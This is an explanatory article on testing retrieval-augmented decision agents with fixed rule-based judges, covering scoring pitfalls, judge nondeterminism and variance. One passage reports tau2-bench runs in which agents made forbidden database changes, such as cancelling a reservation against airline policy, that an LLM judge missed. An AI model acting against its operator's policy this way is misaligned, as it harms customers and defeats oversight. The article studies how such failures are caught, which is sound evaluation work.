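# Testing retrieval-augmented decision agents with rule-based simulated judges: what can be measured and where the results mislead

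## Background: agents that look things up, and the judges that rate their options

A retrieval-augmented decision agent is a software system that fetches records from a store and uses them to choose among options. Most such agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text and, through that text, actions. What the model has learned is fixed when training ends, and it doesn't include a particular company's price list or last week's change to the purchasing rules. Retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind these agents, keeps such material in a searchable store outside the model and supplies the relevant pieces with each question. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters lack.

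The retriever is the component that searches. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance when the retriever runs, whereas in an agent the model chooses during the run whether to search, what to search for and how often. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two designs by this difference in control.

### From a situation to a choice

Suppose a company needs to order a part and has an agent choose the supplier. The numbers in this example are invented.

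| Supplier | Cost | Delivery | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 6 days | 1% |
| B | 300 | 9 days | 2% |
| C | 250 | 12 days | 5% |

The company also has a purchasing policy that sets a delivery deadline of 10 days. The policy is in the agent's store, and the request does not mention the deadline, so the agent sees it only if the retriever returns the policy.

The process has four stages. It starts with a situation, which consists of the request and the agent's options. The retriever turns the situation into a query and fetches records, ideally including the policy. A judge then rates each option based on those records, and a selector picks one, usually the highest rated. A parameter is a value in a retrieved record that is relevant to the rating, such as the 10-day deadline.

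Each stage can fail separately. A retriever that matches exact words takes little compute and often performs well, but Tang and colleagues note that it can miss paraphrases. For example, a query about late delivery may miss a policy that uses the phrase "maximum lead time". The judge would then rate the three suppliers without considering the deadline, and the selector, though working correctly, would choose a supplier based on flawed ratings.

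Real systems seldom keep the four stages so separate. *PlanRAG* (Lee, An and Kim, 2024) comes close with a task called Decision QA, in which a model receives a question, a set of business rules and a database too large to read at once, and must return the best decision. The task uses 301 situations drawn from two strategy video games. In one group of questions, the model must choose the trading city where a merchant would raise a country's profit most, using a profit formula given in the business rules. A single language model planned the analysis, wrote the database queries and named the city. Any rating of individual cities happened within the text it produced along the way.

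*DeLLMa* (2024) describes a method that separates the last two stages, judging the options and selecting one. A language model first lists the unknown quantities that matter to the user's goal and forecasts how likely their different values are. The method then uses the model's preferences to derive a utility for each pairing of an action with a possible state of the world, which is a number for how good the action would be in that state. The selector, which could be one line of code, weights each action's utilities by the probabilities, adds them up, and returns the action with the largest sum.

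Some applied systems also show the retrieved text to a person. *CredWise* (2026), a framework for assessing credit risk, retrieves passages of lending policy and presents them beside a model's prediction, since a reviewer may need to check the policy before relying on that prediction.

### Where the judge stands

A judge can be part of the agent or separate from it. A judge inside the agent rates suppliers A, B and C, and the company orders from the one it rates highest. A judge outside the agent grades the run after the company has placed the order. The same program could in principle do either job, but its mistakes would have different consequences. Overrating supplier C can lead to a bad order if the judge is inside the agent, but only makes the recorded result wrong if the judge is outside.

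The robotics method in *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) uses an inside judge. At each step, the agent's main model proposes several actions. A second model, the verifier, evaluates each action several times, answering yes (1) or no (0). The system averages the answers for each action, executes the action with the highest average, and repeats the process from the new state of the world. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model picks directly among the proposed actions, so the judge and the selector are one component.

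Outside judges are more familiar, because every benchmark needs one. The AI company Anthropic calls them "graders". Its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the world. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, and a grader that reads only the transcript can miss the error.

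*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used judges both inside and outside the loop in one experiment. A model wrote between 4 and 40 answers to each medical or scientific question, an inside judge scored them, and a separate, larger model outside the loop graded the top-scoring answer. The chosen answers beat a single unselected answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. But when the inside judge scored half-finished answers and only the promising ones continued, one model's science score fell from 55.1 to 40.5 at the smallest search budget, a drop that was found only because the outside judge graded the results.

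A live evaluator is a language model that rates options or grades results during a run. A simulated judge is a fixed program that replaces the live evaluator and computes ratings from retrieved parameters. "Simulated judge" is a working term that is not established in the literature. The closest equivalents there are "code-based" and "deterministic" graders, which grade finished runs. Most of the available evidence is therefore about judges that don't affect the run, and applying it to a program that steers the agent during the run requires further argument.

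### How language models became judges

People had long rated machine-written text, but they were slow and expensive and often disagreed. Researchers then wrote automatic metrics such as BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) says these metrics are efficient and reproducible but require a target that someone can formalise. Good advice and good short stories have no such target, so researchers began using language models as judges.

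In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang (2023) gave language models the same instructions, samples and questions that human raters had received. The models also gave higher ratings to the texts that experts preferred. Part of the motive was that human evaluation is hard to reproduce. Researchers now give much the same reason for replacing the models with rules.

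Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later studies in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and compared language models' verdicts on the answers with people's. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also documented biases in the model judges. When two answers were very similar, GPT-4 kept to its verdict in only 65% of cases after their order was switched. When the researchers lengthened a list in an answer by rephrasing its own items, two weaker judges each preferred the padded version for 21 of 23 answers, while GPT-4 preferred it for two.

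Those figures are out of date. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges on the same benchmark and two others, and found that the preference for longer answers had almost vanished. But the well-known agreement rate looks less impressive after correcting for agreement by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons where people had a preference. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51, the highest of the 21 judges.

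Some judges are now agents themselves and can open files or run code before reaching a verdict. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes a test on 55 programming tasks in which such an agent disagreed with the majority view of human graders 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a language model that saw only the final output. Looking at more evidence evidently helps, but it also adds steps that can vary each time the judge runs.

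### Why researchers go back to rules

Zheng and colleagues used language models to grade open-ended answers because a rule-based program for the task would have been extremely hard to write. Such a program is much easier to write when the options form a short list and each has a cost, a delivery time and a defect rate. One that produces ratings can be written in an afternoon, though it is harder to determine whether it uses the right rule.

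Cost is the plainest motive. Say the supplier test has 1,000 cases with three options each, and the live evaluator rates every option five times to smooth out its variation. That makes 15,000 model calls for one retriever and 60,000 for a comparison of four. A fixed program makes none. Anthropic lists code-based graders as fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, and model-based graders as more expensive and non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can bring a different verdict on the next call. (Its list also counts against code that it is brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form.)

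Experiments that use a hosted language model as the judge can also become impossible for outsiders to repeat, because companies replace their models every few months and eventually switch the old ones off. Zheng and colleagues already expected absolute scores to shift when the judge model changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests this with a panel of eight judges that includes four successive releases of one model family, MiniMax-M2 to M2.7, so that the effect of a new release can be separated from the effect of a larger model. A judge that is a short program can be saved along with its data and rerun unchanged.

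The most scientifically interesting reason to fix the judge is to isolate retrieval. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides these systems into a retrieval part and a generation part, each with its own targets, and stresses that overall performance depends on how the parts interact. A single score for the final answer doesn't separate their effects. On Lee and colleagues' trading-city questions, a version of the system that could query the database only once chose correctly 30.5% of the time, but in over 60% of those questions the database returned nothing, so the low score isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgement. With a fixed judge and a fixed selector, the choice depends only on the situation and the records retrieved. If two retrievers then lead to different suppliers for the same request, the difference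 must come from the records.

Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit AI*, took a similar approach to the outside judge. They asked a language model questions about an invented workplace and graded its answers by fixed keyword rules, arguing that a model judge can be biased and hard to interpret. On the 80 questions in their main test set, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 23% with no retrieval, 60% with documents only, and 86% with task records and chat messages as well. The same rules graded all three versions, so a change of grader cannot explain the differences. However, a live model still wrote the answers, only once per question in each version, and the researchers corrected the scores of two answers after seeing them. A simulated judge inside the agent would go further by applying fixed rules to the step from records to choice as well as to the grading.

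### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that shows 74 kg every morning for someone who weighs 70 kg is reliable, because repeated measurements give the same result. It is not a valid measure of weight, because the reading doesn't match the person's actual weight. Correcting the dial would help, but even a perfect scale would be a poor measure of fitness, no matter how many readings were taken.

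Judges can fail in the same way. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always prefers the first answer would get a perfect score for repeatability. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a less extreme case in 2,160 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. The language-model judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring of the final database in only 56.2% of runs. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

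Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in the runs they labelled. The main judge missed at least 10 of them, even though it was given the policy document. A simple rule that made no model call caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one took place. The comparison with the judge was uneven, however, because the rule used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a company running such an agent on real customers would not have one.

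A simulated judge is reliable because its rules return the same ratings every time it is given the same suppliers and policy. Its validity is a separate matter and has at least two parts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the standard names for them, construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure, here perhaps good purchasing. External validity is whether a result from the test would hold in real use, where a live model may be doing the rating.

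The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. The supplier table, for example, has columns for cost, delivery and defects because those are easy to express as numbers, but a real buyer might care just as much whether the supplier answers the phone when a shipment goes missing.

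## How a rule-based judge rates options, step by step

A simulated judge for the supplier example can be a program of about a dozen lines. The scoring rule, like the suppliers, is invented. An offer scores 0 if the goods would arrive after the deadline. Any other offer starts at 100 points and loses points equal to a tenth of its price, plus 5 points for each percentage point of defects.

```
rate(options, records, order_date):
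    policies = purchasing policies in records, in force on order_date
    deadline = settle(policies, "deadline")    # missing or conflicting values
    for each option:
        days, price, defects = the option's fields, converted to
                               calendar days, currency units, percent
        if days > deadline:
            score = 0                          # hard exclusion
        else:
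            score = 100 - price/10 - 5*defects
    sort options by score, then by lowest price    # tie-break
    return options with their scores
```

Supplier A costs 400 and has 1% defects, so its score is 100 − 40 − 5 = 55. Supplier B gets 100 − 30 − 10 = 60. Supplier C needs 12 days against a deadline of 10 and gets 0. The selector orders from B.

B wins partly because of decisions that the formula doesn't show, such as what the program does when two policies disagree. Any one of these decisions can change which supplier gets the order.

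### Turning records into numbers

The program runs after retrieval and should read only what the retriever returned. If it took the deadline from a master copy of the policy, a retriever that missed the policy would look as good as one that found it.

The program then extracts the parameters and gives each one a type, such as number or date. To convert the text "10 days" in a policy, a parser needs the unit as well as the figure. Suppose the suppliers quote working days but the policy's limit is in calendar days. B's 9 working days take at least 11 calendar days, so B misses the deadline. A's 6 working days take at most 10 (leaving public holidays aside), so A wins. A program that compared only the figures 9 and 10 would choose B and give no warning.

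Errors in percentage units can be harder to notice. One database stores 2% as 2 and another as 0.02. If the judge receives all three defect rates as fractions, the defect penalty almost disappears, but B still wins, now with 69.9 points. The mistake becomes visible only when an order's deadline is long enough for C to qualify. C's 5% defect rate then lowers its score by 0.25 points instead of 25, and C wins with 74.75.

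The policy in force depends on the day of the order, so the program should take that day as an input instead of reading today's date from the computer. Otherwise, a rerun after a policy change could pick a different winner from the same data. In *AgentRewind* (2026), a study of agents that recover from errors in long tasks, two of the 82 hand-written evaluators read the clock. One does so harmlessly, because it only sets file times by a fixed offset. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, overrides the device's clock at the start of time-sensitive tasks.

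### When a score of 0 fails to exclude

Giving late offers a score of 0 works only if acceptable offers score above 0. Suppose the company needs ten times as many parts and the prices rise to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,500. A now scores 100 − 400 − 5 = −305, and B scores −210. C wins because it is still late and therefore scores 0.

A safer program removes late offers before it computes any scores and, if none remain, reports that no offer is acceptable. It also needs to handle an offer that breaks several rules at once. The evaluators in *AgentRewind* check their criteria in a fixed order and return feedback on the first one that the agent's work fails. A supplier judge that did the same would mark a late, over-budget offer only as late. Leaving out the budget problem wouldn't change which offer wins, but an agent that acted on the feedback might look for a faster supplier that is also over budget.

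### Missing values

Suppose B's record has no defect rate. The program has to do something, and several reasonable policies lead to different orders.

| Treatment of B's missing defect rate | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Assume 0% | 70 | B |
| Assume the average of A and C, 3% | 55 | A and B tie |
| Assume the worst rate in the table, 5% | 45 | A |
| Drop B | none | A |

Assuming 0% is the most dangerous of these, because it rewards a supplier for leaving the field blank. It is also easy to do by accident, since many programmers default to 0 when a number is missing.

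If the retriever misses the policy and the program applies the same fallback to the deadline, setting it to 0 days, all three suppliers are late and score 0. The tie-break then picks the cheapest, C, which the real policy would have ruled out. With a cautious default of 7 days, A gets the order.

If the program instead treats a missing deadline as no deadline, the scores are 55, 60 and 50, and B wins, just as it does when the program has the policy. Anyone who looked only at the final choice would conclude that retrieval had worked. A program can prevent this mistake by listing the values it assumed with each rating.

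### Conflicting records

A store may also hold two deadlines. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026), a study of how agents' long-term memories handle contradictions, defines two facts as contradictory when they give different values for the same property of the same thing over periods that overlap. A 7-day deadline that ended in March and a 10-day deadline that began in April are therefore compatible. To check for a conflict, the program needs to know when each rule applied as well as when someone entered it, because the newest entry might be a late note about an old rule.

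Wang identifies four strategies for handling real conflicts in production systems. For example, a signed policy from January might set a 7-day deadline and an email from June a 10-day deadline, when both apply to the order.

- Last writer wins: the program takes the email's 10 days, and B wins.
- Evidence-weighted: the program takes the record with the higher confidence value. If that is the signed policy, the deadline is 7 days and A wins.
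- Await confirmation: the program returns no rating until someone in purchasing answers.
- Per-rule policy: the program consults a table of precedence. If signed policies outrank emails, A wins.

In Wang's higher-stakes example, a patient's record lists penicillin and a later entry says amoxicillin. Taking the latest entry keeps amoxicillin, while awaiting confirmation blocks the update until a clinician decides. Wang's system saves whichever fact is rejected in a separate audit row, so someone can later see what the program overruled. If a supplier judge keeps the first deadline it finds without logging the others, no one can see what it discarded, and its choice of supplier may depend on the order in which the retriever listed the records.

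### Ties and weights

With the averaged defect rate, A and B both have 55 points. The program breaks ties by price, so B wins. Breaking ties by delivery time would favour A, as would leaving tied suppliers in table order, which many sorting routines do by default.

Exact ties are uncommon when scores have decimals, but coarse scales produce them often. Live evaluators commonly rate options from 1 to 10. A simulated judge that copies this scale converts scores of 55 and 60 to 5.5 and 6, then rounds both to 6, so two options that the formula scored differently end up tied.

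Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, deliberately treat close scores as ties. Each of their judging programs compares two texts and votes only if the gap between their scores exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that made each program most accurate on 500 examples reserved for this. With a threshold of 6 points, the supplier judge would abstain between A and B, and a tie-breaker would be needed. When all the programs in *Codifying the Judge* abstained, one version of the system picked a winner at random and another called a language model.

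The weights are visible in the formula but can still be hard to defend. Let *d* be the number of points an offer loses per percentage point of defects. A's score is then 60 − *d* and B's is 70 − 2*d*, so B leads whenever *d* is below 10. At the chosen value of 5, one percentage point of defects counts as much as 50 in price. A company whose machines stop when a part fails might set *d* at 15, and A would win. Changing the price weight can also remove B's lead. With *d* still at 5, dividing prices by 20 instead of 10 ties A and B at 75. Since the formula is simple, its designer can publish the weights at which the lead changes along with the result, so that readers who value defects differently can see whether the winner changes.

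### How close published stand-ins come

No published agent study appears to replace its live evaluator with a program that rates options from retrieved parameters. The supplier judge is a reconstruction that combines parts such as parsers, exclusion checks and weighted scores from different systems.

Wang comes closest in its openness about replacing the language-model judge. In every experiment except one, a stub (a small program that stands in for a component during testing) casts the votes. It joins a fixed number, 20260512, to the text of the prompt and computes a hash, a long number that changes completely if a single character changes. The first eight bytes of the hash determine the vote, so the same prompt always gets the same vote.

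The stub doesn't interpret the deadline, or anything else, as a value. Changing "10 days" to "7 days" or adding a comma could alter its vote. Such a stub is adequate for testing whether a memory system logs its judge's verdicts and replays them correctly, which is much of what Wang wanted to know. In the supplier test, it would pick the reference choice about a third of the time, regardless of what the retriever found.

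The rules in *Bias Cascade* (2026) respond to content, but they replace the participant rather than the judge. The study covers 30 simulated social experiments in which a language model normally plays the human participant. Explicit rules took over that role and received only the information a participant could observe. The score was the share of runs with an effect in the prescribed direction minus the share with the reverse effect. The rules scored 0.853, compared with 0.453 for the best language-model simulation.

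The rules had an advantage because the researchers built them for those 30 tasks. But their high score shows that a subject could produce the expected effects from the permitted observations, so impossible tasks don't explain the language models' low scores. A simulated judge can provide the same check in a decision test. If fixed rules can't find the best supplier from the right records, the records probably lack information needed for the decision.

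### Who writes the rules

A dozen lines of code are enough to judge invented suppliers with tidy records. The evaluators in *AgentRewind* average 379 non-blank lines of Python, and the shortest has 222. They inspect the files an agent leaves behind, which can be slightly wrong in many more ways. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) compare rules with model judges for grading an agent that answers questions about scientific computing records. They consider rules transparent, but hard to make complete and prone to errors in unusual cases. Hand-written rules also suit some questions better than others. For example, *GroundEval* (2026), which grades recorded runs by fixed rules, leaves out style and persuasion.

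A language model can write the rules instead. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tried this on the venture capital problem of predicting which startup founders will succeed. Their data came from VCBench, a set of 4,500 anonymised founder profiles covering education, jobs and earlier companies. About 9% of the founders had succeeded, meaning their company went public, was acquired or raised more than $500 million.

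The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a description of the data, eight example rules and profiles of 120 founders, half of them successful. In a single call, the model wrote 30 rules as short Python functions. One checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and had an earlier company that went public or was acquired. The functions then ran on all 4,500 profiles without further calls to the model. Asking a language model 30 yes-or-no questions about every founder would have required 135,000 answers.

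The researchers kept a rule only if the founders it matched succeeded more often than average, the difference was statistically significant, and the rule matched between 1% and 50% of all founders. They then used logistic regression to give each remaining rule a weight based on the founders' known outcomes. For a second round, they showed the model how its first rules had performed and which groups of founders those rules had failed to separate, and asked it for 30 more rules.

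| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Rules, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o judging founders directly | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |

Precision is the share of selected founders who succeeded, recall is the share of successful founders whom the method selected, and F0.5 combines the two with more weight on precision. Mahesh and colleagues present the second-round system as outperforming GPT-4o. Its precision is higher, but its F0.5 is slightly lower. The reported F0.5 also differs from the roughly 29.8% that the usual formula gives for a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3%. Averaging over the five test splits might explain part of the difference. The first-round rules outperform GPT-4o more clearly, with higher scores on all three measures.

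Four of the five second-round rules that the researchers list as strongest each match fewer than 1% of founders, which is below the study's own minimum. The top rule, on cybersecurity experience, matches about 17 founders, of whom about ten succeeded. The researchers also selected rules using all 4,500 founders, including those who later served as test cases, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

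Code written by a model contains hidden choices, just as code written by a person does. GPT-5.2 had instructions to supply a default wherever a field might be missing, and the university rule passes an empty string to the parser when a founder has no recorded ranking. If the parser turned that into 0, the founder would count as a graduate of a top-50 university. Company sizes come as ranges such as "51-200", so whether such a company meets a threshold of 200 employees depends on which end of the range the parser uses. But a reviewer can find these choices in the code and change them.

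The founder data were already organized into fields, so the program didn't have to interpret prose. Huang and colleagues tested programs on free text, using them to predict which of two answers people preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 candidate programs, and fewer than 20 made the final committee for each dataset. The model also chose the weights inside each program, such as how much to subtract for a contradiction. A separate statistical step then estimated how reliable each program was from how often it agreed with the others.

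The committees matched people's preferences in 78.11% of pairs on average, compared with 85.72% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the strongest judge in the comparison. Guessing would give 50%. The committees also ran about 47 times as fast as a mid-sized language model of similar accuracy. These results are for grading finished texts. Comparing prices and delivery times is easier in one respect, because a program can read them directly instead of inferring quality from features such as a change of topic.

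Some scoring methods described as "rules" still need a model to apply them. In *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (2025), a search procedure assembles a scoring rule from written sub-rules, and a language model applies each sub-rule to the text. During the search, the score is the average of the results, weighted equally for efficiency. The rule makes the criteria explicit, but it isn't a simulated judge because scoring each new text requires live model calls.

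### Mixing rules with a model's opinion

Mixed scoring combines both kinds of judge: S = *w* × rule score + (1 − *w*) × model score, where *w* is between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues use it to grade phone agents on tasks such as ordering lunch for someone whose tastes the agent must work out. The rule score covers facts like whether the agent created the order, contacted the right person and stopped after the user refused. The model score covers qualities like how well the result fits the user's preferences and whether the agent asked sensible questions.

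The weight differs by task. It is 1 where code can check everything, 0 where the task is purely a matter of meaning, and in between for some personalised tasks. There the researchers want the model to count for more as more of the requirements depend on the user's preferences. (Their description makes *w* itself proportional to the share of such requirements, which would do the opposite, so they presumably mean 1 − *w*.)

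Chen and colleagues apply the formula to finished runs. An agent would use it to help choose its next action, and the value of *w* could matter as much as any part of the scoring rule. Suppose a live model reads customer reviews and gives A 80 points, B 60 and C 90, while the rule scores stay at 55, 60 and 0. With *w* at 0.5, the totals are 67.5, 60 and 45, and A wins. B wins only if *w* is above 0.8. If *w* is below about 0.15, C wins even though its parts would arrive two days late, because the weighted sum turns a hard exclusion into a penalty that a high enough model score can outweigh.

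*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include music production and animation, splits scoring between code and a model. Code scores any result it can check directly. For something like a rendered scene, a model typically answers narrow questions about the image, many of them yes or no, and code does all the weighting and applies any pass-or-fail conditions. A supplier judge built this way could ask a model whether the reviews complain of unanswered phone calls and subtract 10 points for a yes. If the answer were yes for B, its score would drop to 50 and A would win with 55. C would remain excluded whatever the model answered.

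## What becomes repeatable, and what still varies

The supplier judge returns 55, 60 and 0 every time it is given the same three offers and the same policy. A live evaluator may rate the same offers differently, even within an afternoon. Several things can cause this variation, and a fixed rule deals with some of them better than others.

### Why a live evaluator changes its ratings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

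Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

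The variation comes from rounding and from the way servers batch requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how they split up long sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one, which can change the chosen token when two are almost equally likely. When the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, their improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

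Deterministic serving has remained rare because it slows the server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which one request that needed determinism cut the output of its whole batch by 56%. That loss is shrinking, though. *CoRun* (2026) describes a deterministic method that produces 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant approach. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines a server effect other than batching. Some servers reuse saved calculations when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, which can change the answer even if each request runs alone. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, makes the sampling repeatable but does not remove these server effects.

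None of this affects the supplier judge, which does a handful of sums in a fixed order.

The wording of the judge's instructions is a harder problem, because lowering the temperature can hide its effect. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of answers. They used 48 wordings of the instructions, showed each pair in both orders, and repeated every combination four times to separate the effect of wording from random variation between calls. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls would disagree from about 35% to 0.6%, but their measure of how much the verdict depended on wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. A simpler measure that didn't correct for the small number of repeats showed no change.

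Suppose answer A has a 62% chance of winning under one wording of the prompt and a 38% chance under another. At temperature 1, both wordings produce mixed verdicts, and most of the disagreement looks like chance. At temperature 0, the judge always picks A under the first wording and B under the second, so anyone who repeated only one wording would see perfect consistency.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, points out that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used. Likewise, a simulated judge's perfect agreement with itself supports conclusions only about the rule it applies. The designer chooses that rule's weights and defaults, much as a researcher chooses the wording of a prompt. B wins when the defect penalty is 5 points and A wins when it is 15, but rerunning either version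 would never reveal the other result. Researchers therefore have the same reason to test several defensible rules as they have to test several wordings of a prompt.

The order of the options still affects newer models, as it did GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' tests. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed three small models 1,120 pairs of answers, then showed them each pair again in reverse order. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3%, 44.4% and 76.2% of pairs. On harder pairs, even the best judges in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases.

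Some of that inconsistency may be chance, since a judge can give a different answer when the same call is repeated. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* compared four judges and found that differences between identical calls accounted for 76.3% of all disagreement for Qwen and 88.5% for GPT-OSS, while order was the largest source for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A rule that scores each option separately is unaffected by order unless it breaks ties by position in the table.

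Model updates can also change a judge's verdicts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automatic essay scoring, treats instability between versions as a property to measure alongside a judge's severity. A saved program avoids this problem, but even an unchanged judge's error rate can vary. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that one frozen model judge wrongly accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which agent had produced them. A fixed rule's error rate could vary in the same way.

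| Source of variation | With a simulated judge |
|---|---|
| Random sampling by the judge | Removed |
| Server load and caching at the judge | Removed |
| Wording of the judge's instructions | Removed, but the choice of weights and defaults takes its place |
| Order of the options | Removed, unless position breaks ties |
| Updates to the judge model | Removed if the researcher saves the code and libraries |
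| Sampling and server effects in the agent's own model | Remains |
| Tool failures, timeouts and retries | Remains |
| Which cases are in the test | Remains |

### How much each source adds to a mean score

Researchers usually report a mean over many cases, so the importance of the judge's variation depends on its share of the uncertainty in that mean. Suppose a test has *m* cases, the agent runs *k* times on each, and the judge grades each run *r* times. If all the errors are independent, then

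variance of the mean = (case variance + agent variance/*k* + judge variance/(*k* × *r*)) / *m*

Case variance measures how much the cases differ in difficulty. Agent variance measures how much the quality of the agent's work changes between runs of the same case. Judge variance measures how much the score changes when the judge grades the same run again. Averaging *r* judgments of each run divides the judge variance by *r*. Averaging *k* runs of each case divides the agent variance and the remaining judge variance by *k*, and averaging over *m* cases divides all three terms by *m*. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses a similar nested decomposition for scenarios, generated answers and judges. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a version for code checked by a deterministic program, so its decomposition has no judge term.

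A fixed rule sets the judge term to zero and leaves the other terms unchanged. This may reduce the standard error (the square root of the variance of the mean) only slightly. As an invented example, suppose the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 30 points between cases, 20 between agent runs and 10 between judgments. The standard errors are then:

| Design | Live evaluator | Fixed rule |
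|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 1 run, 1 judgment | 3.74 | 3.61 |
| 100 cases, 1 run, 4 judgments | 3.64 | 3.61 |
| 100 cases, 4 runs, 1 judgment each | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| 400 cases, 1 run, 1 judgment | 1.87 | 1.80 |

Quadrupling the number of cases helps far more than replacing the judge.

The judge accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty if the researcher wants to know only how the agent does on these 100 cases, because differences between cases no longer add to it. The rule then lowers the standard error of the single-run design from 2.24 to 2.00. Comparing two retrievers on the same cases also removes some of the variation between cases, because an easy case tends to be easy for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating the difference case by case. It advises against changing the temperature just to reduce the variance.

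Repeated runs cannot replace new cases. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* shows that treating *R* runs of each case as independent makes the error bars too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (*R* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of variance between cases. If the agent and the judge are both deterministic, ρ is 1. Five runs on 100 cases then contain no more information than one run, and counting them as 500 independent results would make the error bars less than half the proper width.

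The formula describes an outside judge. An inside judge's variation belongs to the agent term, because its ratings determine what the agent does. Suppose a live evaluator's ratings average 55 for supplier A and 60 for supplier B, and each rating is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. A would outscore B in about 24% of runs, or about 6% if each supplier's score were the average of five ratings. The fixed rule picks B every time, which removes this part of the agent variance but leaves the part that comes from the agent's searches.

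### When bias outweighs noise

The formula covers only errors that change from one measurement to the next. A judge can also be wrong in the same direction every time. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both kinds of error. Its benchmark has 100 data-engineering tasks adapted from companies' production code, each with its own grading script that checks the agent's output in a live database. The researchers had two language models grade one set of 100 outputs by Claude Opus 4.8 three times, using prompts that followed the scripts' scoring criteria.

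| Grader | Mean score out of 100 | Average standard deviation per output |
|---|---|---|
| Grading scripts | 74.3 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.1 | 6.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 1.99 |

If errors on different outputs are independent, they partly cancel in the mean. Dividing 6.35 by the square root of 100 suggests that GLM 5.2's inconsistency adds about 0.64 points to the standard error of a single grading. The real figure must be somewhat higher, because 6.35 is the average standard deviation and the formula should use the average variance, which gives more weight to extreme cases. Two outputs had standard deviations of about 55 points, which raises the minimum to 0.94.

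Even so, the noise is small compared with the 7.8 points by which GLM 5.2's mean exceeded the scripts'. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much more consistent, with noise of around 0.2 points by the same simple division, but its mean was 10.1 points above the scripts'. Anyone choosing between the two judges on repeatability would have picked the one that agreed less with the benchmark.

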